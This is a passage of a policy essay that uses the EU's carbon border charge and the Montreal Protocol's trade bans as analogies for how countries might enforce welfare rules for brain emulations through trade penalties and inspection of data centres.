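### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

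The charge has applied since January 2026, but importers will not know their final bills for that year until 2027. They will then have eight months to buy certificates for all of their 2026 imports, according to SteelOrbis in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. From 2027 they must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half the emissions embedded in their imports since the start of the year.

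| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Imports start to incur the charge |
| January 4, 2027 | The Commission is due to publish the price for the last quarter of 2026 |
| February 1, 2027 | Certificates go on sale, with weekly prices for 2027 imports |
| September 30, 2027 | First declarations and certificates are due |
| January 1, 2028 | The charge extends to 417 more products, if the EU adopts the latest deal |
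| July 1, 2028 | Online and other distance sales lose any exemption based on value, under the same deal |
| 2034 | Free allowances end in the industries that CBAM covers |

The extension to more products is meant to close a gap in the original rules. A European maker of metal furniture has to buy steel whose price includes a carbon cost, while a foreign competitor can use steel without that cost and sell the furniture in Europe without paying the charge. Protecting European steelmakers can therefore push the manufacture of steel goods abroad.

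In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 types of product that contain a lot of steel or aluminum. National governments wanted about 200 and the European Parliament more than 450, according to Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments*. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that governments and Parliament provisionally agreed on 417 on December 1, 2026. Both still have to adopt the deal formally.

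SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* lists three tests for choosing these products. Carbon must make up at least 5 percent of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10 percent of the EU market, and making the product must cause at least 150,000 tons of emissions. A product that fails any of these tests can avoid the charge, which is reasonable if carbon has little effect on where companies make it. The extension should raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

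The deal would also let the Commission suspend the charge on particular goods after a sustained rise in prices, or in unforeseen circumstances that seriously harm the EU market. National governments had wanted the price threshold to be a rise of more than 50 percent lasting at least six months. Such a clause protects buyers, but it also gives them a reason to lobby for exemptions whenever the charge becomes expensive.

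CBAM protects European producers in the EU market but not when they export. They are losing their free allowances, while their competitors abroad may face no carbon cost. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund to help companies at risk, on condition that they invest in cutting emissions. A border charge would leave the same gap for a country that had a welfare floor for emulations and sold much of their work abroad.

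### Sending the clean output to Europe

A foreign producer can reduce its bill without reducing its emissions. For example, a company might have two steel mills of equal size, one emitting one ton of carbon dioxide per ton of steel and the other three, with each sending half of its output to Europe. If the company sends all of the clean mill's steel to Europe and sells the dirty mill's steel elsewhere, the average emissions per ton of its exports to Europe fall from two tons to one, but its total emissions stay the same.

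European officials call this resource shuffling. According to Mondaq, the national governments wanted to ban a harmful form of it, where a company deliberately exports its cleanest output to Europe, has no plan to clean up the rest, and doesn't face a comparable carbon price. For high-risk goods and countries, importers would have to show that this had not happened. The Parliament wanted the Commission to impose country-wide default values on these imports from the start.

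If the charge depends on the individual plant's emissions, companies have a reason to shuffle their output, sending the cleanest goods to the EU and the rest elsewhere. If it depends on a national average, they gain nothing by shuffling, but they also gain nothing by cleaning up a single plant. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found this to be one reason border taxes have a weak effect. The provisional deal includes measures against harmful shuffling, but the EU has not yet published the legal text, so it isn't clear how much importers will have to prove. A firm that employed emulations could presumably shuffle even more easily, by assigning its best-treated workers to customers in countries with a welfare floor.

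The Commission also worried about two other ways of lowering the bill. An exporter might move the last stage of production to a country with a lower default value, or make steel or aluminum from factory offcuts, which the original rules counted as having no emissions even though making the metal had burned fuel. The Commission proposed rules against both, and national governments supported narrower rules on moving production.

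None of this shows how much shuffling has taken place. Governments have good reason to expect it, because it can be much cheaper than rebuilding a steel mill. But measuring it would require data on each plant's emissions and where its output went, before and after the charge began. The first declarations, which are not due until September 2027, will supply only part of that data.

### What has changed so far

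It is too early to tell whether CBAM has reduced leakage. In 2026 the EU is withdrawing only 2.5 percent of free allowances, which costs a European mill whose emissions match the benchmark about €2.60 per ton of steel. That gives mills little reason to move abroad, so the charge has had little new leakage to prevent. Companies planning mills that will run for decades may already be responding to the rules for 2034, but their decisions would affect investment before trade.

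The available trade figures mostly describe the period before the charge, so they provide a baseline for measuring its effects. Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, citing the Turkish trade ministry's analysis of Commission data, reports that the EU imported 156 million tons of covered goods from 2023 to 2025, of which 69 percent was iron and steel. Ukraine supplied 21.2 million tons, Türkiye 18.3 million and Russia 16.1 million. If 2026 imports turn out to be lower, the cause will be hard to isolate, because buyers had a reason to stock up before the charge began.

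The evidence that the charge has influenced policy abroad is better, though still limited. Türkiye passed a climate law in July 2025 and issued binding rules for its own emissions trading system in August 2026. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, presents both as part of the country's response to European climate policy, including CBAM. That is plausible, since Türkiye sells so much steel to Europe. But Türkiye also has its own target of net-zero emissions by 2053, and a law firm's account can't establish what the country would have done without the charge.

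The list of recognized foreign systems is weaker evidence. South Korea's system began in 2015, eight years before the EU adopted CBAM. Norway and Iceland will join CBAM in January 2027, as SteelOrbis reports in *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from January 2027*, but they already took part in the EU's emissions trading system. To show that CBAM spread carbon pricing, researchers would need to find countries that adopted or tightened carbon pricing because of the charge.

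Forecasts give little reason to expect CBAM to have a large direct effect on global emissions. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, even the best possible border taxes barely reduced emissions. Those taxes covered far more trade than CBAM does and were available to every government, so CBAM alone should do less in that model. ICAP reports that the Commission's rules on foreign carbon prices are expected to encourage wider use of carbon pricing, which could matter more than the direct effect.

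The strength of the charge depends partly on European politics. Smith reports that allowance prices passed €92 in January 2026 and then fell after the Commission signaled that it would revise the trading system, and that the price of CBAM certificates follows allowance prices. The Commission published its proposals in July. Neder (2026) writes in *EU ETS amendments*, a paper for the climate group Sandbag, that both these proposals and a draft from the member of the European Parliament leading work on the issue would increase free allowances. If the extra allowances went to industries that CBAM covers, the EU would have to reduce the charge on imports to match, because it can't easily charge foreign producers for a cost that it no longer imposes at home.

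### India's objection and the Commission's reply

India's government argues that CBAM is unfair to developing countries. It points to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention, under which rich countries, which have emitted much more in the past, should take the lead in cutting emissions. On this view, a charge set at the European carbon price holds Indian exporters to a standard that the convention does not set for them. Whether the charge breaks trade law is a separate dispute.

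The European Commission replies that it treats imports and European goods alike. Its *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that tying the price of certificates to the price of allowances keeps the carbon cost of imports consistent with the cost European producers face. An exporter with clean production pays little, and one that has already paid a carbon price at home gets credit for it.

This is a good answer to the charge of protectionism, at least for exporters that can verify their emissions. It does not address India's main complaint, that equal treatment is unfair when countries differ so much in wealth and past emissions. The default values also weaken the Commission's case. Two mills with identical emissions but no verified figures can face very different bills if they are in different countries, and a country with poor statistics may get a default based on the world's dirtiest exporters.

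Verification is likely to be hardest for small producers. A hypothetical cost of €50,000 a year would add 50 cents per ton for a mill exporting 100,000 tons to Europe, but €50 per ton for one exporting 1,000. The Parliament proposed simpler reporting for the least-developed countries and technical help for developing countries, but no exemption from the charge. *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*, in The Brussels Times, summarizes the December deal and mentions possible exemptions for the EU's own remote regions but none for poor countries.

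The EU could meet much of the complaint by returning the revenue to the countries the goods came from. Importers would pay the same amount, so European producers would keep their protection. But governments abroad would lose one reason to price carbon themselves, since they would get the money either way. The Commission has proposed spending a quarter of the revenue from 2028 and 2029 on its fund for European industry, which makes India's objection harder to dismiss.

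## What did the Montreal Protocol's trade bans do, and where did they stop?

The Montreal Protocol's members stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty, a harsher penalty than a tariff or a border charge. They also paid poorer members to switch to other chemicals, which partly met the kind of objection India now makes to CBAM. By 2009 every UN member had joined. However, the bans never covered goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, and work done by emulations most resembles those goods.

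The main chemicals the Montreal Protocol controlled were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols, blew bubbles into foam and cleaned circuit boards. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, and goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Later agreements required them to phase out these chemicals almost completely by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten extra years.

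### From the chemicals to refrigerators

The trade rules are in *Article 4* of the amended Protocol, which the UN Environment Programme publishes. They start with the chemicals and extend to products and technology.

| Trade with non-members | What the treaty required | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chemicals | A ban from January 1990 on the main CFCs and on halons, used in fire extinguishers | Extended the ban to chemicals they added later |
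| Exporting the chemicals | A ban from January 1993 | Extended it from developing-country members to all members |
| Importing products that contain the chemicals | A list of products, then a ban | Listed six kinds of product, from May 1992 |
| Importing products made with the chemicals but not containing them | A decision by January 1994 on whether a ban was feasible | Decided in 1993 that it was not |
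| Exporting technology for making or using the chemicals | Efforts to discourage it, and no new subsidies | Adopted no outright ban |

The import ban prevented a company from moving its CFC factory to a non-member and selling the output back to members. Under the export ban, a country with no CFC factories of its own could lose its supply if it stayed out of the protocol.

UNEP's copy of the 1987 text shows that the export ban first applied only to developing-country members. Rich members could still export to non-members, but an accounting rule discouraged it. The treaty counts a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a country made 100 tons of CFCs and sold 30 to a non-member, its official consumption was 100 tons, not 70, so the exported tons counted against its own shrinking allowance. Exporters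 therefore had a reason to urge their customers' governments to join.

The product list covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation and some ingredients for plastics. Members never drew up product lists for the chemicals they added later. The OECD explains that those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could take effect, and that the main producers had joined the protocol by then.

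The clause on technology exports was weaker than the bans. Members promised to discourage these exports "to the fullest practicable extent" and to stop offering new subsidies, aid or export credits for them. They exempted equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives. For emulations, the nearest equivalent would be controls on exporting computing hardware.

A non-member can be exempted from the bans on chemicals and products if it supplies data showing that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and a meeting of the members confirms this. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that a ten-member committee evaluated non-members' data to decide which deserved exemption. Under a similar rule, a country that protected its emulations well but chose not to join the treaty could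 keep trading with members. Nordhaus's tariff would penalize that country for staying outside the club.

An exemption like this needs careful checking. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets members accept comparable permits from non-members. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (De Anzizu, 2023) describes how wildlife traders passed banned goods through non-members to make them look legal. Members then refused such permits unless the non-member had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible.

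### Goods made with the chemicals

In the 1980s factories used CFCs to make many goods, from electronics to frozen food, that contained little or none of the chemical once finished. A company in a non-member country could keep cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and sell the boards to members. Article 4 therefore required members to decide whether they could restrict such imports. In 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/27*, members asked their panel of technical experts to study the question.

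According to the OECD's summary, the panel found that a laboratory could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at high cost, and would find nothing in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Because the range of goods was so wide and each one used so little of the chemicals, the panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members accepted this in 1993. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they found that a ban or restriction was "not feasible" under the treaty "at this stage", and asked the panel to review the issue at regular intervals.

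The issue came up again with methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil and stored crops. UNEP's *April 1997 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* includes a section on products made with methyl bromide but not containing it. According to the OECD, it was practically impossible to verify whether a producer had used the pesticide, and the members did not pursue a restriction. The index of decisions in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists nothing that reopened the 1993 finding. The members had little reason to reopen it, because by 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the protocol, with about 120 million people in total and no significant producers or consumers.

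The United States reached a different conclusion about the same kind of goods. *Ozone Depleting Chemicals Tax*, a guide from the American tax authorities, explains that Congress responded to the treaty with a tax that covers imported items made with the chemicals. The regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *52.4682-3*, lists the taxable products in a table and sets rules for calculating the weight of chemicals used to make them. The Tax Adviser later reported that tax officials had started testing printed circuit boards in laboratories.

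The American tax looks more like CBAM than like the treaty's bans. If officials overestimate the chemicals used in a product, a tax on it will be somewhat too high, but a ban could keep it out altogether. A tax can therefore be based on rougher information. The American figures may still be inaccurate, but this difference means that "not feasible" was a judgment about bans or restrictions under the treaty, at a cost the members would accept.

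### Why emulated work falls into the same category

Suppose an employer deletes an emulation after it writes a piece of software. The customer receives the same file as if the employer had let the emulation retire. Nothing in the file shows whether the emulation agreed to be copied or was paid. A laboratory could find CFC residues in some products, but no test of the file could reveal how the emulation was treated. A rule on such work would be a process-based measure, which depends on how a product was made rather than on the characteristics of the finished product.

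The ozone treaty could work despite this gap because members also controlled the chemicals themselves. A factory that cleans circuit boards with CFCs needs a continuing supply of them, so customs officers don't need to examine the circuit boards if nobody will make or sell the chemicals.

The corresponding step for emulations would be to ban the export of emulation files to lax jurisdictions. This would probably work much less well, because factories use up CFCs and have to buy more, but a producer with one stolen file can make as many workers as its hardware will run. A ban on products that contain emulations, such as a robot with an emulation inside it, would be easier to enforce because inspectors would have something to look for. But a company could avoid that ban by keeping the emulation abroad and sending only its work.

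### Why countries joined

Negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the bans. Some thought it was to persuade countries to join, while others thought it was to keep industry from moving to non-members and regarded wider membership as a side effect. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the treaty's trade rules, concludes that they did much to attract signatories.

The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving their production to avoid the treaty. The bans may have prevented such moves. But if nearly every country joined for other reasons, there would also have been few moves, because companies had almost nowhere to go.

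The economist Scott Barrett argues that the bans made joining self-reinforcing. Suppose, for illustration, that a country trades the covered goods with 100 others, that trade with each is worth $1 million a year to it, and that joining costs it $20 million a year. Members and outsiders can't trade these goods with each other. The example leaves out the benefit of the ozone layer because every country gets it whether or not it joins.

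| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining ($ million) | Value of staying out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 |

The country prefers to stay out when fewer than 60 others have joined and to join when more than 60 have. By joining, it makes staying out less attractive for everyone else. The example therefore has two stable outcomes, one where nobody joins and one where everyone does. In Nordhaus's club, by contrast, even a small group can gain by taxing imports from outsiders. A trade ban raises no revenue, and a small group that imposes one loses most of its trade in the covered goods.

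Payments can start the process. If someone else covers the $20 million, the turning point falls from 60 countries to 50. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals have the same effect because they reduce the cost of joining. The treaty's success is commonly explained by trade bans, money or substitutes. These explanations can all be right, and each factor makes the others more effective.

The money came from the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in London in 1990. It covers developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. Rich members agreed to provide about $1.3 billion for 1991 to 1999, including $80 million for the entry of India and China. Payments to poorer members of an emulation club could play a similar role.

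According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting, but membership grew rapidly afterwards. The OECD regards the fund as critical for bringing in India and China, and says the bans then gave nearly every other country a reason to follow, which it calls an "accelerator factor". Barrett makes a similar argument. The timing suggests that the bans were too weak on their own. But in London the members also started to extend the export ban to all members, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of a tougher penalty.

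Studies of individual countries give some evidence of why they joined the Protocol. Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* covers three that joined for different reasons. Thailand joined early, in 1989. It made none of the controlled chemicals and risked losing its suppliers, and it expected to export a lot of electronics. India joined in 1992, mainly because it expected money and technology. Its industries sold mostly at home, but its CFC producers were building more capacity than the domestic market needed and would have lost export customers if India had stayed out.

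South Korea is the most disputed case. It could probably have produced all the CFCs it needed, so a ban on trading them was not much of a threat. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the OECD argues that the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. Jha and Hoffmann agree that trade mattered but doubt that it mattered as much as some people claim, since South Korea did not join until 1992.

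The delay seems weak evidence against the importance of trade. When South Korea joined, it used 0.62 kilograms of the chemicals per person, too much to qualify for the ten-year delay, and it was expected to contribute to the fund, so it can hardly have joined for the money. However, the threat to its electronics came largely from a possible restriction on goods made with CFCs, which the members abandoned the year after South Korea joined. If the threat worked, it did so before anyone knew whether members could carry it out. Governments negotiating over emulations would know about that difficulty from the start, so a similar threat would be less convincing.

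The available statistical evidence is indirect. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified amendments to the treaty sooner, especially if the agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. This supports the idea that governments will accept environmental rules to protect their trade. But the finding is about later amendments, and the incentive came from separate trade deals, so it can't show how much Article 4 did to bring countries into the original treaty.

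The same study found that as limits tightened on one group of substitute chemicals, countries used more of another group, HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Trade agreements amplified the shift, and clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals did not appear to affect it. A welfare floor that covered only copies of human brains could likewise encourage companies to use other digital minds that might also suffer.

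DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, puts more weight on industry. American companies already faced restrictions at home and expected more, so they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. Some of the main CFC producers also developed the substitutes and could expect to sell more of them if other countries gave up CFCs. The OECD notes that some alternatives saved money. Texas Instruments, for example, saved over $300,000 a year by redesigning its production to reduce the need to clean circuit boards.

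It isn't clear what could replace emulations the way substitutes replaced CFCs, but the best candidate may be software that does the same work and cannot suffer. Companies selling it would have a commercial reason to support strict welfare rules, much as CFC producers came to support international controls. Without such software, every member would keep paying for rest and other protections, and the cost of joining would not fall as it did with CFCs.

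### Smuggling and secret production

Joining the treaty did not guarantee compliance with it. The OECD cites a 1997 estimate that smugglers were moving about 20,000 metric tons of the chemicals a year. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted CFCs, which were cheaper than the alternatives. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes a wave of smuggling through Florida, particularly the port of Miami, in the mid-1990s.

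Legal trade made smuggling easier to hide. Rich countries could still supply developing ones, and the treaty's limits did not cover recycled chemicals, so traders could label new CFCs as recycled. It is hard to tell from the gas itself whether it is new or recycled. In 1997 the members agreed to require licenses for imports and exports, but smuggling has continued with newer chemicals. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that Italian authorities seized 14 tons of HFCs in March 2025.

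Bans on trade with non-members do little about cheating by members. Members mostly respond to violations with advice and financial help. Victor reports that a threat to cut off Mauritania's funding after it failed to report data got almost immediate results. Members have been more reluctant to restrict trade with one another. In 1997 they banned exports of used or recycled supplies of a chemical from any member still producing it after its deadline, but they rejected a wider proposal to stop trading the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

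This would be a serious weakness in a treaty on emulations, because a lax jurisdiction could pass a welfare law, join and then ignore the law. It might face a smaller penalty than a country that openly refused to join. The treaty would need to restrict trade with members that failed to enforce the floor, and that would require evidence of what happened inside their data centers.

For ozone, some of that evidence came from atmospheric measurements. Developing countries were supposed to stop producing CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, by 2010. Scientists later measured unexpected emissions and traced them to eastern China, in research that Matthew Rigby and others published in 2019. Lundberg and colleagues cite this research as evidence that China had increased its production and use of CFC-11 in violation of the treaty. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting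 on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) says the reviews that followed identified a range of vulnerabilities in the treaty's institutions.

The scientists could detect the emissions without entering a Chinese factory because CFC-11 drifts through the air across borders. But a company that deletes its emulations or denies them rest releases nothing that instruments abroad could detect.

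## What would have to be measured, and how could it be checked?

A trade penalty for mistreating emulations would depend on evidence from inside foreign data centers, and the amount of evidence needed would depend on the design. A product-level charge, modeled on CBAM, requires measuring both the emulated labor that went into each import and how the producer treated the workers. A country-level penalty, modeled on Nordhaus's tariff, requires only a judgment on whether a jurisdiction maintains the welfare floor. Nobody appears to have compared the two designs for emulations, so the case for either relies on analogy with carbon and on invented numbers.

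### Judging the product or the country

Suppose a foreign company sells software that emulations wrote. To set a product-level charge, an inspector would have to find out which emulations worked on the software, for how many subjective hours, and how much rest and pay they got. If they also served other customers, the inspector would have to work out how much of their time went to each job.

The charge would be harder to calculate for software than for steel, because a company can write a program once and sell it a million times, while every ton of steel needs its own time in a furnace. If the program took 10,000 hours to write, the authority could spread those hours over all the copies sold. But nobody knows the total when the first copy is sold, so the authority would probably have to estimate it and correct the bill later.

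For a country-level penalty, an inspector would read the jurisdiction's law and then check a sample of employers to see whether anyone enforces it. Suppose one data center in 20 breaks the rules. If inspectors visit 60 centers at random, the chance that they miss every offender is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 percent. That chance is about the same whether the country has 600 data centers or 6,000. This assumes that inspectors have a complete list of data centers and can recognize a violation. Some employers break the law in every country, so governments would also have to agree on how many violations make a jurisdiction lax.

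Under a product-level charge, an employer in a lax jurisdiction pays nothing once an auditor has confirmed that it gives its workers all the required rest. Under a country-level penalty, the same employer pays the same percentage as a neighbor that gives no rest, which comes to slightly more money. In the earlier example, an hour of work costs $1.25 with rest and $1.00 without. If prices equal costs, the employer that gives rest pays 6.25 cents per hour of work under a 5 percent tariff, while its neighbor pays 5 cents.

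A good employer could avoid the charge by moving its workers to a country with a floor, if that country had spare hardware. Losing such firms would also give the lax country a reason to change its law. But an employer that owned its hardware or depended on local clients might have to stay where it was and pay the charge.

A country-level penalty looks more practical where a government openly has no welfare floor, because its laws are enough evidence. It works less well where the law is adequate but enforcement is patchy. Importing countries could also combine the designs by presuming that work from a lax jurisdiction fell short of the floor and letting individual employers prove otherwise, much as CBAM's default values put the burden of proof on the producer.

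### Calculating a product-level charge

By analogy with CBAM, the charge on an import would be:

charge = (subjective hours worked × cost of the floor per hour) − what the producer already spends on welfare

Suppose a job takes 10,000 subjective hours and the floor requires 2,500 hours of rest, which cost $1.00 each in hardware. The floor then adds $2,500 to the cost of the job, or $0.25 for each hour the job takes. A producer that provides no rest owes the full $2,500. A producer that provides half the required rest has already spent $1,250, so it owes the other $1,250.

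Inspectors would have to count subjective hours. Ten emulations running at 100 times human speed for ten hours of clock time work a total of 10,000 subjective hours. An inspector who counted clock time would record 100 hours and charge $25.

If the authority's default for this kind of software were 12,000 hours of work with no rest, a producer without verified figures would owe $3,000.

| Rest the producer gave | Charge with a verified figure | Saving compared with the default |
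|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $500 |
| Half | $1,250 | $1,750 |
| All | $0 | $3,000 |

If an audit costs $1,000, the second and third producers will pay for one and the first will not. The default therefore partly sorts producers without anyone inspecting the worst of them. But it fails if it is too low. A producer that used 20,000 hours and gave no rest ought to pay $5,000, so it would accept a default of $3,000.

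An authority might estimate the hours from the price. If an hour of emulated work costs at least $1.00 in hardware, a job that sells for $10,000 probably contains no more than 10,000 hours. But if wages are at the top of Hanson's range, around $4.00 an hour, the same job contains only 2,500 hours, and a charge based on 10,000 would be four times too high. A company that sells to its own foreign branch could also lower the estimate by setting an artificially low price.

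The last term in the formula also needs care. If hardware costs only $0.80 an hour abroad, a producer can give all 2,500 hours of rest for $2,000 and still owe $500, even though it has fully met the floor. Another producer could spend $2,500 on virtual scenery, give no rest and owe nothing. It would be better to count the hours of rest and value each at the domestic cost, though this works only for protections that inspectors can count.

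### Why welfare has no equivalent of a ton of carbon dioxide

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, so CBAM can use one unit for steel, cement and fertilizer. A welfare floor would cover several things that have no common unit. It isn't obvious how many hours of rest make up for a deletion, or whether any amount of pay makes up for work without consent.

Rest is the easiest to count, because an inspector could compare hours worked with hours off. But an hour off may not be restful if the employer leaves the emulation in an empty virtual room or interrupts it every few minutes. Pay comes in ordinary money, but an employer that also rents the worker its hardware could take the pay back by raising the rent. An emulation that is created and ended on the same day would also have little time to spend its wages.

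Inspectors could instead ask emulations how they feel. Companies would then have a reason to make them give cheerful answers, and Saad warns in Meditations on Digital Minds of "ethical treatment washing", in which a firm makes cheap changes to the user interface so that its digital minds merely seem happy. Inspectors might be harder to fool if they could look inside the emulation. Hanson expects that even shallow mind reading would help courts establish whether an emulation was in pain. But customs officials would need to agree on which brain states count as distress, and how bad each one is, before they could turn them into a number.

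They would also have to agree on what welfare is, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom discuss three families of theory. On the first, a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain; on the second, if the person gets what they want; and on the third, if it contains goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. An emulation that enjoys its work but never learns anything or meets anyone would do well on the first theory and badly on the third.

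The second theory is especially easy to exploit with digital minds, because a designer could create one with preferences that are trivial to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a mind that wants there to be at least 14 stars. A faithful copy of a human brain would have ordinary human wants, but some of the adjustments Hanson expects developers to make might reduce them.

There is also no natural scale for comparing how strongly two minds want something. Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. If an emulation's utility is 2 for rest and 1 for work, multiplying both numbers by 1,000 leaves all its choices unchanged, including its choices between gambles. Its behavior therefore can't show whether the true gap is 1 or 1,000. One solution is to give every mind's preferences equal weight, but Shulman and Bostrom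 object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind.

These problems are less severe for two unmodified copies of the same person, since a lost hour of rest presumably affects both in about the same way. They get worse as the minds become less alike.

Importing countries can avoid part of the difficulty by basing the charge on the cost of compliance rather than on how much workers suffer. The $2,500 in the example is the producer's cost advantage, which would be the same if its workers had barely noticed the missing rest. Charging that amount is enough to stop the producer from undercutting competitors, but it wouldn't secure protections against deletion or forced copying, because a rich producer could pay and carry on. Importing countries would probably have to make those protections a condition of sale.

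### Consent that an employer can manufacture

Consent looks like the most promising way around these disagreements. If a worker with a human mind understands the terms and accepts them, officials might not need their own theory of what is good for it. But Bostrom and Shulman's warning about compliant minds that copy themselves applies even to digital minds as capable as a human adult, and they add that others can engineer consent.

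A company could get a workforce that consents to terrible terms with little engineering. Suppose it scans 1,000 people and offers each emulation a job with no rest and deletion at the end of the day. Only one accepts, and the company makes a million copies of it. An inspector who interviewed the workers would find that they all consent and that none of them is lying or has been threatened, even though 999 of the 1,000 emulations first offered the job refused it.

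Employers could go further than picking volunteers. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how developers might try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, test the results, and build the next generation from the copies that did best. It also describes using staged situations to test the copies' loyalties. Shulman is writing about productivity and trustworthiness, but the same methods would work to remove the tendency to complain. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan points out that humans would at first control both which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Employers could therefore finish selecting workers before any of them were in a position to bargain.

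Not every unusual agreement is a product of manipulation. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone in the first group might sincerely regard deletion as harmless if a recent copy carries on. Bostrom and Shulman do not object in general to giving digital minds particular motives. They think such minds should be likely to approve of having been created, but that nobody should create one likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

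Inspectors could still make consent more informative by asking how many of the people originally scanned had accepted the terms, and what happened to those who refused. They could also start up a copy saved before the company began its training and ask what it thinks of the job. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar safeguard for changes to a mind, in which earlier saved states approve or veto later modifications. Asking the earlier copy would expose consent that came from training, but it wouldn't help if the company had picked the one willing volunteer in 1,000, whose earliest copy would also say yes. A floor would therefore need some protections that workers cannot sign away.

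### What inspectors could learn inside a data center

Researchers have not studied how to inspect the treatment of emulations, but since 2023 a small literature has developed on how governments could verify international agreements about artificial intelligence. Researchers in this field worry about dangerous AI systems and want to check what someone else's computers are doing without exposing trade secrets. An inspector of emulations would face much the same problem.

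The simplest method is on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They estimate that the vast majority of the other methods they review need years of research first, although more physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

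Counting a site's chips puts an upper limit on how much work it could have done. Suppose a data center has 1,000 chips and an emulation needs ten of them to run at human speed. In a 30-day month the center has 720,000 chip-hours. Its owner declares 40,000 subjective hours of work and 10,000 of rest, which together use 500,000 chip-hours. The owner also declares 200,000 chip-hours of ordinary computing. That leaves 20,000 chip-hours, which could run at most 2,000 undeclared hours of emulated work, or 5 percent of the declared amount. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of bookkeeping "compute accounting".

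Reporting total hardware use has a serious gap when applied to emulations. Rest uses hardware too, so an employer whose workers were due 10,000 hours of rest could make them work through it and report the same total. Electricity meters are unlikely to close the gap. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), power readings with only a minimal further check give a loose limit on how much undeclared computing a site could be doing. Additional checks tighten the limit, but they still concern only the amount of computing, so they wouldn't show whether workers were resting.

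To check whether the records are true, a verifier could re-run a random sample of the declared computing on machines that both sides trust and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart describe this method for AI training, and call the need for mutually trusted machines "a tall order". Re-running emulations also raises a moral problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, a verifier who re-runs an hour of mistreatment makes somebody live through it again. Inspectors would do better to examine stored records of the emulation's state, if the employer has to keep them.

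*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these methods, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

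One of the chip features would suit welfare inspections well. It lets two parties load encrypted information into a protected part of a chip, where only a program both have approved can read it. The employer would supply its records, the inspector would supply the tests, and the program would output only a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the chip feature.

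Their paper covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they warn that the sensors' margin of error could mask smaller ones. Nobody knows how many chips an emulation would need, so it isn't clear how large a workforce could go undetected. At the ten chips per worker assumed above, 1,000 chips would run 100 workers at human speed.

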